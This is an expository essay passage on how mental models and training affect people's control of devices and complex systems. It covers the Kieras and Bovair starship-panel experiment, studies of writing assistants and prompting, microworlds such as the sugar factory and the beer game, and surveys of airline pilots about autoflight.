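Kieras and Bovair pointed out in 1983 that explaining how a machine works to people who misunderstand it may be a waste of time. Hardly anyone understood the telephone network, but almost everybody could dial an overseas call. Some large makers of word processors apparently left such explanations out of their manuals on purpose. Their customers learned to use the programs anyway, although many of their mistakes seemed to come from not knowing how the programs worked. To find out how much an explanation helps, Kieras and Bovair built a machine that nobody had seen before.

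### The starship control panel

The machine was a small panel with an on/off switch, a three-position selector, two push buttons and four lights. The aim was to make one of the lights flash. Half of the 40 participants learned only this about it. The other half first learned that the panel fired the phasers (energy weapons) of the starship in the television series *Star Trek*. Power from the ship flowed into an energy booster, and from there into a main and a secondary accumulator. The selector connected one accumulator to the phaser bank, and that accumulator's button fired it. The booster and the main accumulator each had a light that came on when the part had power and was working, but the secondary accumulator had none.

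This second group, the model group, studied a diagram of the parts and had to pass a short test on them. Both groups then practised the same ten procedures until they could do each one three times in a row without a mistake. Two procedures were for a working panel and eight for a panel with a fault. With some faults the other accumulator would still fire the phasers, but otherwise the right response was to report a fault and switch off.

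The model group took 194 seconds on average to learn a procedure, compared with 270 for the rote group, and made about half as many errors while learning. Over three tests, two on the same day and one a week later, the model group handled 80% of the trials correctly, compared with 67% for the rote group. It also took about 17 seconds to carry out a procedure, compared with 20 for the rote group.

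Kieras and Bovair deliberately made four of the procedures longer than necessary. For example, participants learned to set the selector and press a button before reporting a booster failure, although the dark booster light already showed that nothing would fire. A week later, the model group skipped the unnecessary steps on 48% of the occasions when it could, and the rote group on 16%.

The model group saved about 760 seconds over the ten procedures, but it had already spent 1,141 seconds learning about the starship. A person who needed only those ten procedures, and only for that afternoon, would have finished sooner by memorising them.

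The averages also hide large differences between situations. The table gives the share of people in each group who did the right thing a week later.

| Told to use | What had failed | Rote group correct | Model group correct | Rote group used a shortcut | Model group used a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main accumulator | Nothing | 95% | 99% | None possible | None possible |
| Secondary accumulator | Secondary accumulator | 63% | 100% | None possible | None possible |
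| Main accumulator | Booster | 74% | 78% | 32% | 72% |
| Main accumulator | Main accumulator | 53% | 44% | 0% | 28% |
| Main accumulator | Phaser bank | 21% | 11% | None possible | None possible |

Each group had fewer than 20 people, so one person's mistake changes most of these figures by about five percentage points, and only the large differences mean much. When the panel worked, nearly everyone remembered what to do, with or without the explanation. When the secondary accumulator failed, everyone in the model group switched to the main one, while a third of the rote group got it wrong.

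In the last row, the main accumulator's light is on but nothing fires. The phaser bank must be broken, and the other accumulator can't help because it feeds the same phaser bank. The model group could have worked this out from their diagram, but most of them tried the other accumulator anyway, as the rote group did. The model group had probably settled on the simpler rule of always trying both accumulators.

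In 28% of the model group's errors, compared with 5% of the rote group's, people never pressed the firing button because they had wrongly concluded that the panel could not work. Kieras and Bovair used this difference to rule out the idea that the story had merely made people try harder, since extra effort should not have produced more of this kind of error.

### Which facts help

Kieras and Bovair concluded that an explanation helps when a person can infer the steps of the procedure from it, and that its depth hardly matters. They tested this in a second experiment, in which participants had to work out the procedures themselves while thinking aloud. The model group reasoned directly from the parts and found the procedures in almost the shortest possible time. The rote group found similar procedures by trial and error, with much more effort.

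The panel shows the difference between useful and useless facts quite clearly.

| Fact about the panel | What a learner can infer |
|---|---|
| The booster feeds both accumulators, and its light is on when it works | If the light is off, report a fault at once |
| The main accumulator's light is on when it works | If the light is off, go straight to the secondary accumulator |
| The secondary accumulator has no light | The only way to check it is to select it and press its button |
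| Both accumulators feed the same phaser bank | If the main one is lit and nothing fires, the other won't help |
| The panel fires a starship's weapons | Nothing about which control to use |
| How an accumulator stores energy | Nothing about which control to use |

The last two rows cover a system's overall function and the general principles behind it, both of which Kieras found unimportant in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*. He also wrote a computer program that worked out the steps for operating a device from a description of it. He expected people to pause longer before steps that required more inference from the program, and the timings from the experiment supported this.

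His finding also partly answers a possible objection to the first experiment. Both groups saw controls with labels such as "ES" and "FM", which stood for something only in the model group's version. The story might have helped simply by giving people a reason to remember the letters. If so, knowing what the panel was for should have helped by itself.

The same test applies to the thermostat. It is useful to know that the furnace burns at only one rate, because users can infer that a higher setting won't heat the house faster. Knowing that some thermostats contain a metal strip that bends as it warms doesn't help them decide where to set the dial.

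### Routine and unfamiliar problems

Frank Halasz and Thomas Moran (1983), in *Mental Models and Problem Solving in Using a Calculator*, compared the two kinds of teaching on a calculator with an ENTER key, like some of those in Norman's study. Half of their students learned step-by-step methods for standard problems. The other half also learned how the calculator stores numbers in a stack, with the newest on top. The two groups did equally well on routine problems, but the students who knew about the stack did better on unfamiliar ones.

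Suppose a student using a calculator that stacks its numbers has learned to add 2 and 3 by typing 2, ENTER, 3 and plus. To subtract the resulting 5 from 10, she types 10 and presses minus, and gets −5. If she has memorised only the usual sequence, she can see that something is wrong but not what. Knowing that the minus key subtracts the top number from the one beneath it would let her see that the 10 landed on top of the 5. She could then change the sign, or start again with the 10 at the bottom.

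On the control panel too, the explanation helped little when everything worked but a lot when the secondary accumulator failed. People learn the steps of a routine task through practice, so they have nothing left to infer. The explanation helps when something breaks, when a problem is new, or when the learned method is needlessly clumsy. On the panel it also helped somewhat with ordinary learning, since the model group learned the first procedure in 260 seconds, compared with 427 for the other group. But this was the learners' first contact with the controls, when every step was unfamiliar.

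In 1987, *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* described the evidence on how different kinds of knowledge affect performance as mixed, and noted that researchers had studied people's models of only simple devices. Fein, Olson and Olson addressed the second point in 1993 by teaching people to operate a more complicated device, and again found that a mental model helped. This makes it less likely that the effect was peculiar to one simple panel, though even the more complicated laboratory device is much simpler than an airliner.

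### Explaining systems that learn

Sanchez and colleagues cite Kieras and Bovair, along with experiments on a music recommender, for the claim that understanding a system's inner mechanisms can improve learning, retention and satisfaction. These benefits aren't guaranteed. A recommender learns much of its behavior from data, so a diagram of its parts doesn't show which songs it will get wrong.

Todd Kulesza and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, taught some users of a music recommender how the program chose songs. These users quickly came to understand its reasoning better, and those whose understanding improved most were also the most likely to get the program working to their satisfaction. This fits the rule from the control panel, because listeners could correct the recommender, and knowing what it bases its choices on can help them work out which corrections are worth making. But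 the link between understanding and satisfaction is a correlation, and people who care a lot about music may both learn more about the program and take more trouble to adjust it.

In a follow-up, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza and colleagues varied the explanations themselves. People's understanding improved more when the explanations covered more of what the recommender did than when they were strictly accurate about it. However, people found very simplified explanations harder work and stopped trusting them.

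A recent experiment with a writing assistant had the opposite result. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) showed one of two videos to each of 48 people who knew little about such tools. The four-minute functional video explained how to request suggestions and steer them with instructions. The nine-minute structural video covered the same material and added that a language model produces the suggestions, that the program filters them, and that the text already on the page affects what comes next. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a job cover letter. The researchers had set up the assistant so that two of every five suggestions contained a grammar or spelling mistake.

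The structural group understood the system better, according to a short quiz, but its letters contained more errors, not fewer as the researchers had expected. This group also accepted more of the faulty suggestions per word written. The groups requested, accepted and edited suggestions at similar overall rates, and raters judged their letters equally relevant, clear and suitable in tone. The structural group found the assistant easier to use, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of ratings they had compared.

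The researchers suggest, as one possible reading, that the longer explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent, so that people checked it less. There are good reasons for caution. In their pilot study of eight people, the difference ran the other way, with faulty suggestions making up 22% of those the functional group accepted and 11% of those the structural group accepted. In the main study, two-thirds of the functional group were native English speakers, against 42% of the structural group. The researchers found no sign that this imbalance explained who accepted faulty suggestions, but they did not report the same check for errors in the finished letters, where a writer's own English would matter most.

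I would put more weight on the absence of a benefit than on the harm.

The rule from the control panel predicts this result. The extra five minutes explained where suggestions came from but gave viewers no way to infer which were faulty, because the program chose at random which ones to spoil. The useful step was to read each suggestion before accepting it, which requires no knowledge of language models. All the participants noticed that some suggestions contained errors.

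### Teaching people what to type

Another approach teaches people how to write a good request without explaining how the system works. Tran, Marwan and Price (2026), in *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, ran a randomised trial of a 45-minute lesson of this kind. They analysed results from 55 students in a first-year engineering course, most of whom were not taking a programming course.

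The lesson taught students to describe a small program in plain English so that a language model could write it. They practised specifying the input, the output, how the program should turn one into the other, any conditions, and unusual cases such as an empty list. They also practised repairing failed requests. A fill-in template combined these parts and ended with an example input and its output. The lesson was built around the three gaps in the gulf of envisioning. The control group spent the same 45 minutes learning to follow Python code line by line.

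Before and after the lesson, students tried eight problems. Each showed only examples of inputs and outputs, such as a list of numbers and the same list without the negative numbers and zeros. The student had to spot the pattern and write a request that made the model produce a working program.

Scores rose by 10.8 percentage points in the prompting group and 1.1 in the control group. After adjusting for earlier experience, Tran and colleagues estimated the lesson's advantage at about three-quarters of a problem out of eight. The 95% confidence interval ran from just below zero to about one and a half problems, so the lesson may have had little or no effect, or a fairly large one. Some of the measured gain may also have come from practice rather than skill at prompting, because only the prompting group had practised on three problems of the same type as the test. The first author designed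 the lesson and taught every session.

Students in both groups also rated their own ability to write requests and judge the results. The prompting group's ratings rose by 35.4 points on a 100-point scale. The control group's rose by 21.9, although it had learned nothing about prompting and its scores had barely changed. Asking students only whether they felt better at using the model would have made both lessons look successful.

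### Learning by trying

A third option is to let people explore the system themselves, but without any guidance they often don't learn much. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* describes learners who formed wrong analogies for a simple programmable robot and didn't test them, until the robot did something they could not have predicted from the analogy. Most people also stop exploring once they can do the job. Experienced users of one text editor kept repeating a change by hand when a single command would have made it everywhere, and on the Unix operating system, 20 of about 400 commands accounted for roughly 70% of use.

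Pilots need to go further than that, but airline courses rely heavily on fixed procedures. A Dutch simulator experiment, published in 2024, tested exploratory training for autopilot failures instead. The 45 volunteers were private and other general aviation pilots who could fly on instruments but had no training on any specific airliner. All received the same 15 minutes of explanation and two hours of practice.

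In one of several practice failures, a blocked tube gave the autopilot a false airspeed, which disrupted the mode that climbs by holding a chosen speed. Vertical-speed mode did not depend on that reading and still worked, so a pilot who knew which modes used which sensors could work out what to select. Each pilot flew every failure twice. The first time, one group had to find the fault alone, another had two hints from the instructor, and the third knew the fault and the remedy in advance, as all the pilots did by the second attempt.

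The pilots then flew six test flights, four of them with failures they had not practised. The group that had explored with hints identified 74% of the faults, compared with 51% for the pilots who had explored alone and 49% for those who had known the answers. The three groups scored about the same on a multiple-choice test of how the autopilot worked, so exploring with hints seems to have taught pilots to reason from what they saw to what had failed, rather than teaching them more facts.

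The hints appear to have made the difference. The test measured fault finding, which only the exploring groups had practised, but the pilots who explored without hints did no better than the group that knew the answers. A serious limit on the result is that the groups did not differ reliably in how many of the test problems they solved in time. Naming the fault is useful, but a pilot also has to choose a mode that still works.

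### Short lessons and small machines

The pilots' lesson was the longest of these, at two hours, but it was too short for some of them, who had trouble choosing a suitable mode even before anything failed. The writing-assistant, prompting and pilot studies all tested people on the day they were taught. Kieras and Bovair tested people again after a week, and the gap in correct procedures had shrunk from 12 percentage points on the first test to 7. That result doesn't show how much of the gap would remain after a year. If Javaux is right that routine flying makes pilots forget the rules they seldom need, a test straight after the lesson measures their knowledge at its best.

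The size of the machine also matters. A complete explanation of a panel with four main parts took 19 minutes. A 737's autopilot has far too many rules to explain completely, so an instructor has to leave most of it out, and the experiments give only a rough idea of what to keep. The best guide is still Kieras and Bovair's advice to teach the facts from which a pilot can work out what to do.

The biggest limitation of these experiments may be their choice of learners. Nobody had a theory about the starship panel beforehand, and Rismani and colleagues deliberately recruited people who knew little about writing assistants. Experimenters have also given drivers correct or incorrect descriptions of a driver-assistance system, but those drivers may not have had beliefs about it either. In contrast, Bill and the physics students who kept their old idea of force already had theories. Replacing a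 belief is probably much harder than supplying a first one, and a 45-minute lesson for beginners can't show how to do it.

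## Simulated worlds: how people learn to control complex systems

Unlike the learners in the teaching experiments, many operators control systems that no one has explained to them and that keep changing while they think. Psychologists have studied this problem with microworlds, which are simplified computer simulations of complex systems. Participants try to control the simulation, usually with little idea of how it works inside.

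### Why researchers built them

In the 1970s psychologists studied problem solving mostly with puzzles such as chess and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver sees everything and nothing changes between moves. But in running a factory or a town, many variables affect one another, so a decision has several effects. Some are delayed, and others never appear on any display.

Buchner (1995), in *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving*, describes two groups who tried to bring complex problems into the laboratory. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent kept his simulations small enough to analyse. In his 1977 study, people ran a simulated city's transport by changing the time between buses and the price of parking, which affected the number of passengers per bus and the number of free parking spaces. Two linear equations described the simulation. People learned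 to control it reasonably well but answered questions about it badly, and Doyle reports that how well they controlled it was uncorrelated with their knowledge of how the variables were related.

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner instead built a simulated town with more than 2,000 linked variables. Running it was more like a real job than controlling a small system. But researchers could not say exactly how far a participant fell short, as they can in a small system, because nobody could calculate the best decision in the town.

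### The sugar factory

The best-known small system comes from Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*. The participant manages a sugar factory and chooses a workforce on each turn. The factory starts with 600 workers and an output of 6,000 tons, and the target is 9,000. Dienes and Fahey, in *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system*, give the rule, which participants never see:

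new output = 2 × workforce − last output + N

The workforce is measured in hundreds and output in thousands of tons. N is −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability, so an output of 8, 9 or 10 counts as a hit. Output cannot fall below 1 or rise above 12.

The best workforce is halfway between the last output and the target, which the table rounds up because the workforce has to be a whole number. Leaving N aside, a constant workforce of 9, which looks like the natural choice for an output of 9, produces 18 − 6 = 12 on the first turn, 18 − 12 = 6 on the second, and 12 again on the third. The output averages 9,000 tons, but the factory never produces that amount on any turn.

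| Turn | Output with 900 workers every time | Workers under the halfway rule | Output under the halfway rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6,000 | 600 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 12,000 | 800 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 12,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

With the random term N included, a manager who followed the halfway rule would hit the target about 25 times in 30. The results of the manager who always hires 900 depend on luck, because N can either shrink or widen the swings.

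Berry and Broadbent ran three experiments on tasks of this kind. Practice improved people's control but not their answers to written questions about the system. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to talk aloud as they worked. Talking aloud had no effect by itself. On average, people who were better at controlling the systems answered fewer questions correctly.

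### Unconscious skill or remembered cases

Broadbent and his colleagues concluded that people learn both deliberately, gaining knowledge they can report, and passively, picking up which things tend to go together without being able to put this into words. The negative correlation suggested that each kind of learning interfered with the other.

Eleven years later, Berry co-wrote a paper that challenged that reading, *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995). It pointed out that the factory has 12 possible outputs and 12 possible workforces, which makes 144 combinations. A manager who keeps the output near 9,000 tons sees few of them, while one who swings between extremes sees many more. The questionnaire asks about combinations from the whole range, for example what happens when the output is 6,000 tons and the manager hires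 900 workers. A bad manager may have seen the output jump to 12,000 tons in that situation and can answer from memory.

They tested this on 38 students at the University of Bonn, who played two blocks of 30 turns. In the second block, students who encountered more combinations tended to hit the target less often (a correlation of −0.40) and answer more questions correctly (+0.37). Overall, students correctly answered 56% of questions about combinations they had encountered and 39% of questions about those they had not.

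The direct correlation between control scores and answer scores was much weaker, at −0.10, and could easily have been chance. It became strongly negative only after a statistical procedure excluded ten students who did well at both tasks or badly at both. Because the procedure sorted students by these scores, a strong negative correlation among the rest is not surprising. The better evidence is that the number of combinations, which the procedure did not use, also correlated strongly with both scores among the remaining students.

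A second experiment, with 81 students, partly contradicted the theory. Half of the students had a new target in every block, so they met more combinations, about 40 compared with 31. Under the theory, they should have answered more questions correctly, but they answered fewer. They had apparently seen too many combinations to remember any of them well. They did learn a crude rule that the largest workforce gives the largest output and the smallest gives the smallest.

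The same paper gives reason to doubt that people learned much control over the factory. Five of the 38 students in the first experiment had said that 9,000 tons needed about 900 workers. Buchner and colleagues simulated 5,000 managers who hired 900 workers on every turn. The managers' scores ranged from 0 to 29 hits out of 30 and averaged about 10. The students averaged 7.6 hits in the first block and about 9 in the second. The comparison is rough, because all the students faced the same sequence of random changes, but the typical student did no better than a manager who never looked at the output. Berry and Broadbent's own participants scored somewhat higher. Still, a person can reach a respectable score by always hiring the same number of workers, and questions about the factory's rule would not reveal this habit.

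Dienes and Fahey argued that managers build up a "look-up table" of situations and the responses that worked in them. To look for these memories, they had 20 volunteers complete 80 turns, then showed them each of the 12 possible outputs and asked them to choose a workforce for it without learning the result. The volunteers chose well for 26% of the outputs they had met before and 7% of those they had not. Their learning barely extended to new cases, whereas it would have done so if they had found the rule.

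Dienes and Fahey also asked the volunteers which outputs they remembered seeing. People were no more likely to respond well to an output they recognised than to one they did not. Dienes and Fahey concluded that the table is a list of particular cases that people can use without consciously recalling them. The evidence is fairly thin, because most people see nearly all the outputs in 80 turns, which leaves few new ones to test. Some volunteers had seen all 12, so they could not be included in the key comparison.

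In another experiment, by William Stanley and colleagues (1989), learners wrote full instructions for the task after every block of ten turns, and other people then tried to follow them. Learners sometimes improved suddenly, but their instructions only became useful to others at least four blocks later. People can apparently do a task well for some time before they can explain how.

The opposition between two kinds of learning that the original correlation seemed to show has not held up well. The weaker claim, that people act on memories they cannot report, has held up better. In *Whether Skill Acquisition is Rule or Instance Based*, Taatgen and Wallach argue that what people learn depends on the task, and that the sugar factory's rule is so hard to find that people rely on remembered cases instead.

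A delay of a single turn can hide a simple rule from people trying to control a system. In an experiment by Dienes and Fahey, participants chose how friendly to be to an imaginary person called Ellis on a 12-point scale and tried to keep him "Polite". In one version, Ellis was always two points less friendly than the participant had just been, give or take one. In the other, he responded in the same way to what the participant had done one turn earlier. Each version was given to 24 people. In test situations, people chose a good response 62% of the time in the version without a delay and 43% in the version with one. People without the delay found a rule and applied it to new situations, while those with the delay relied on remembered cases, although always being "Friendly" was the best tactic in both versions.

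The psychologist Magda Osman later looked at more than the sugar factory studies, bringing together research on control from engineering, management and psychology in *Controlling Uncertainty* (2010). In Medical Xpress' *Controlling uncertainty* (2010), she says that this research contains no evidence for trusting gut feelings, and that intuition can set people back. She thinks people do better when they monitor their own actions as well as the system. Her warning is consistent with the look-up table, which works only near the cases it contains. A manager may remember that 800 workers turn an output of 7,000 into 9,000. If output is still 7,000 but the target moves to 3,000, that memory doesn't help him, whereas the halfway rule gives 500 workers.

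### What people bring with them

The sugar factory's rule is also unlike that of any real factory, where output does not fall because it was high last week, so participants who know something about factories start with a false model. An experiment by Jens Beckmann, which Buchner describes, isolates this effect. Participants controlled a system with three inputs and three outputs, presented to some as a machine with dials and gauges and to others as a cherry tree that responded to water, light and warmth with cherries, leaves and insects. The equations were identical, but people learned a good deal about the machine and nothing about the tree, presumably because they already thought they knew how trees work.

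The story can also improve people's performance. Hesse, Spies and Lüer (1983) asked people to contain an epidemic in a small town, and told some that it was smallpox and others that it was influenza. The underlying system was again the same. The smallpox group took more time, thought more about what they were doing and controlled the disease better. People may therefore perform worse in a low-stakes simulation than they would if they cared about the result.

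### Dörner's town

In a 1983 study by Dörner and his colleagues, 48 people each governed a simulated town called Lohhausen as mayor over eight two-hour sessions. They could change taxes, housing, working conditions and leisure facilities, and were told only to make sure the town prospered. They had to ask the experimenter for any information they wanted, and he entered their decisions into the computer.

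Some towns prospered while others ran down. Dörner was most interested in the unsuccessful mayors, and he described several errors that they and the participants in his other simulations shared:

- They thought in chains of causes rather than networks, and so overlooked side effects. In Moro, a simulated region of nomadic herders, drilling wells feeds more cattle for a while, until the larger herds exhaust the pasture and the groundwater.
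- They underestimated exponential growth. A population that grows by 7% a year doubles in about ten years, and people tend to expect a much smaller change.
- They jumped from one problem to another without finishing any, or buried themselves in a small one that they could handle.
- When they felt they were losing control, they reflected less, acted faster, held on to simpler and more rigid explanations, and set vaguer goals. Dörner called this a "cognitive emergency reaction".

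These descriptions are appealing partly because they are easy to recognise, but Buchner gives reasons to treat them with care. The Lohhausen study found that self-confident people governed better, but the researchers measured confidence after the task, when people knew how they had done. Joachim Funke later showed that such correlations are much larger when people fill in the questionnaire after the task. Confident people may also have found it easier to keep questioning the experimenter. More generally, the researchers identified the errors by watching people fail, so the errors cannot independently explain the failures.

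One experiment gave evidence against the idea that poor controllers reflect too little. Wiebke Putz-Osterloh had people practise asking themselves questions, such as whether they had a precise goal, before they tried to control the Moro simulation. They controlled it no better than people who had not practised, and they could not say more about how it worked.

### Beer and the goods on the way

The management scientist John Sterman used the beer distribution game, in which a single common mistake has measurable consequences. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player ships beer to the customer below and orders more from the supplier above. Orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs a player 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer costs a dollar a week. The retailer's customers buy four cases a week for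 the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), Sterman analysed 11 games played by 44 Massachusetts Institute of Technology students and business executives. Demand rose once, from four cases to eight, yet peak orders averaged 15 cases at the retailer, 19 at the wholesaler, 27 at the distributor and 32 at the factory. Teams' costs averaged $2,028, about ten times the $204 they would have incurred with a good ordering rule.

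Sterman fitted an ordering rule to each player's decisions. Most players ordered roughly what they expected to sell, plus part of the gap between the stock they wanted and the stock they had. They gave goods on order only about a third of the weight they gave goods in stock.

In a simplified example, two retailers each want 12 cases in stock, and deliveries take four weeks. Weekly sales have just jumped from four cases to eight, and four cases a week are already on the way. One retailer orders eight cases plus however many its stock is short of 12. The other also counts the cases already on order. Negative stock means cases owed to customers.

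| Week | Stock, ignoring goods on order | New order | Stock, counting goods on order | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | −4 | 24 | −4 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 36 | 0 | 12 | 8 |

The retailer who ignores the goods on order keeps reordering the same missing cases, and his stock climbs to 52 in week 10. Then he orders nothing for weeks, and his supplier sees demand collapse. In the game, the supplier makes the same mistake in responding to these exaggerated orders, as does each supplier further up the chain. When Sterman asked players afterwards what customers had done, most assumed that demand had risen and fallen, though their own orders had caused the swings.

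### Bathtubs and department stores

Sterman also asked whether people understand accumulation at all. A stock is a quantity that builds up, such as the water in a bath, and flows fill and drain it. The water rises whenever more runs in than out, even if the tap is gradually closing.

In *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?* (2009), Matthew Cronin, Cleotilde Gonzalez and Sterman showed people a graph with two lines, the number of people entering a department store each minute and the number leaving. Among graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, more than nine in ten could say when the most people entered and when the most people left. Fewer than half could say when the store held the most people, and only about three in ten when it held the fewest. The store is fullest when the line for people leaving crosses above the line for people entering. Many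 chose the moment the gap between the lines was widest, which is when the store was filling fastest.

Cronin and his colleagues tried to make the question easier by replacing the graph with a table or text, reducing the number of data points, using a more familiar setting, and giving people a reason to get it right. The errors persisted. The researchers concluded that people assume a stock should rise and fall with its inflow.

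Helen Fischer and Gonzalez (2016) disputed part of this in *Making Sense of Dynamic Systems*. They gave 148 people a similar problem and found fewer errors when the presentation drew attention to the overall pattern rather than to individual points. Errors also fell when people first did an exercise in noticing large shapes rather than small ones. That exercise cannot have taught anyone about accumulation, so at least some of the people who get the store question wrong must understand accumulation but fail to apply it.

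The mistake matters outside the laboratory because many machines control stocks, such as the heat in a house. The husband who thought it wasteful to turn the thermostat down at night misjudged how heat builds up in a house and escapes from it.

### A wrong model, or no time to use the right one

An operator may make a mistake because they believe something false, or because they are too busy to apply what they know. Training can help correct a false belief, but an operator who is too busy needs a better display or a lighter workload. To find out which is the cause, a researcher can remove the pressure and ask the operator only about the relation involved in the mistake.

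By this test, the department store errors come from how people think about accumulation, since participants had only one graph to read and nothing to control. Their beliefs seem fragmentary, though, because they answer better when the problem is presented differently. The emergency reaction, by contrast, is mostly an effect of pressure, because Dörner describes people abandoning methods they had been using a few minutes earlier.

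The beer game is harder to classify. On the board, players could see some of the goods on their way to them, so they had the information. The arithmetic was simple, but they had to do it every week while filling orders and keeping accounts. Diana Wu and Elena Katok (2006), in *Learning, Communication, and the Bullwhip Effect*, found that training could improve people's understanding of the system without making orders any steadier. Orders became significantly steadier only when players had some hands-on experience and could then agree on a strategy together. A player with a correct model of the supply chain and its delays may still order too much because he expects the others to panic, perhaps rightly, and wants to get ahead of them.

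### From students to operators

Most participants in these studies were students who spent an hour or two with an unfamiliar system. Trained operators have years of experience and usually some theory of the plant. Buchner and colleagues expected long practice to change the pattern, because a person who eventually works out the rule can both control the system and answer questions about it. Sanderson (1989), in *Verbalizable knowledge and skilled task performance*, ran four experiments to find the conditions that determine whether skill comes with knowledge people can put into words.

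The few studies of experts are inconsistent. Reither compared aid workers who had spent six to eight years in developing countries with graduates about to start the same career, using a simulated West African region. The novices were more likely to think in causal chains and to ignore side effects, so experience seems to reduce the errors Dörner described. Putz-Osterloh compared seven economics academics with 30 students. The academics ran a simulated tailoring company better than the students, partly because they could weigh conflicting goals such as higher profits and higher wages. They were not clearly better at Moro, although they learned more about how it worked and described better strategies. In a repeat with business students as the experts, they controlled both systems better than other students did, but their strategies were no better.

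Executives in the beer game also made the usual mistake, though they had more reason than most people to know about delivery times. Jay Forrester, who founded the study of such feedback systems, thought that even a skilled investigator could not reliably predict how five or six linked variables would behave. *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making*, a review of the experiments, found that a task's complexity usually affected both how people performed and what they could say about the system, while no measure of thinking style consistently predicted results. This suggests that experienced people will have much the same trouble as students when a system is complex enough.

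Researchers have begun to apply the findings to real jobs. In *Applying Insights on Categorisation, Communication, and Dynamic Decision-Making*, Edmunds, Harris and Osman (2022) use them, together with research on how people classify what they see and pass on uncertain information, to analyse a short-term tactical decision at sea. The laboratory studies can suggest what might go wrong there, but they can't show how often it will, because a naval officer has colleagues, procedures and instruments that people running the simulated sugar factory did not have.

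The finding most likely to carry over to real plants is that people respond well to situations they have met before and poorly to new ones. A plant that runs steadily for years gives its operators thousands of hours of practice in a small part of its operating range. Their record will look excellent, as it would for a manager of the simulated sugar factory who happened to stay near 9,000 tons. To find out how they would handle other conditions, an instructor has to expose them to those conditions, which is safe only in a simulator.

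## Surveys, interviews and simulator tests: what airline pilots know about autoflight

Airline flying resembles the steadily running plant in that a pilot on regular routes practises the same few uses of the automation thousands of times. Since the 1980s, researchers have asked pilots what they know about autoflight (the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management system, or FMS) and have tested some of them in simulators. Pilots are useful to study because airlines train and examine them, so any gaps in their knowledge remain despite formal teaching.

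### Surprises in ordinary flying

In the mid-1980s the human factors researcher Earl Wiener spent three years studying Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The 757 was an early "glass cockpit" airliner, in which computer screens replace many of the dials. Wiener (1989) reported in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* that the pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on workload and errors. Among pilots with more than a year on the 757, about 55% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20% agreed that there were modes and features of the flight management system they did not understand.

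Those percentages don't show what surprised the pilots. Nadine Sarter and David Woods therefore sent the same two statements to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and also asked them to describe every surprise and puzzling mode they could remember. They received 135 replies from pilots who averaged 944 hours on the aircraft. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, report that about two-thirds still encountered surprises and about 45% did not understand some modes. Of the 104 pilots who had never flown a glass cockpit before, 54% did not understand some modes, compared with 11% of the 19 who had.

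The table gives most of the difficulties the pilots described.

| Kind of difficulty | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Typing data into the FMS | 54 | The computer rejects an altitude limit because another software version needs a different format |
| How vertical navigation works out its path | 38 | The aircraft stays level at the point where it should start down |
| Mode changes that nobody commanded | 28 | The reversion from vertical-speed mode |
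| Rarely used features | 14 | Setting a required time of arrival |
| Guidance bars on the attitude display | 11 | The bars call for a needlessly abrupt change of pitch |
| Knowing which target is in force | 10 | The altitude on the panel overrides the one in the computer |
| Choosing between several methods | 10 | There seem to be too many ways to do one job |
| Data that do not carry over between pages | 9 | A new cruise speed leaves the old descent speed in place |
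| Leaving approach mode | 6 | The usual buttons have no effect |
| Partial failures | 3 | The pilot can't tell which functions still work |

Vertical navigation (VNAV) is the mode in which the computer flies a climb or descent it has calculated. When Sarter and Woods combined several kinds of problem with VNAV, it accounted for more reports than anything else. In one case, controllers told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. When they reached the calculated point for starting down, the aircraft did not descend. By the time they worked out why, their speed had fallen from 280 knots to 190. The aircraft then dived at 6,000 feet a minute to regain its path, reached its maximum speed and set off an alert at air traffic control.

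The counts are a poor guide to how common each problem was. Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with a striking incident to report may have been the most likely to reply. The airline was also running three versions of the software at the time, which explains many of the data-entry reports. But a survey like this can also miss problems, because pilots cannot report a gap in their knowledge until something exposes it.

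In 1998, Edwin Hutchins, Holder and Hayward repeated part of Wiener's survey at another airline. They sent it to 2,909 pilots of the Boeing 757 and 767, and 575 replied. *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation* (1999) reports that these pilots gave much the same answers as Wiener's, although they had more than twice as much experience on these aircraft. On a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 is strong agreement, responses averaged 3.4 for the statement about surprises and 2.5 for the one about modes they did not understand. Pilots with more hours in automated aircraft reported fewer surprises and fewer modes they did not understand.

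One group of 105 generally less experienced pilots tended to say that the automation helped them stay ahead of the aircraft, but also that it surprised them and that they did not always know its mode. Hutchins and colleagues called this attitude "magic", a word they had heard pilots use. The survey also showed that pilots' answers can reflect what they ought to do. Some who admitted that they did not always check the mode display wrote in the margin that they knew they should.

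None of these surveys tested whether the pilots' beliefs about the automation were correct. A pilot may say he understands every mode only because he no longer encounters the ones he doesn't understand.

### Training by recipe

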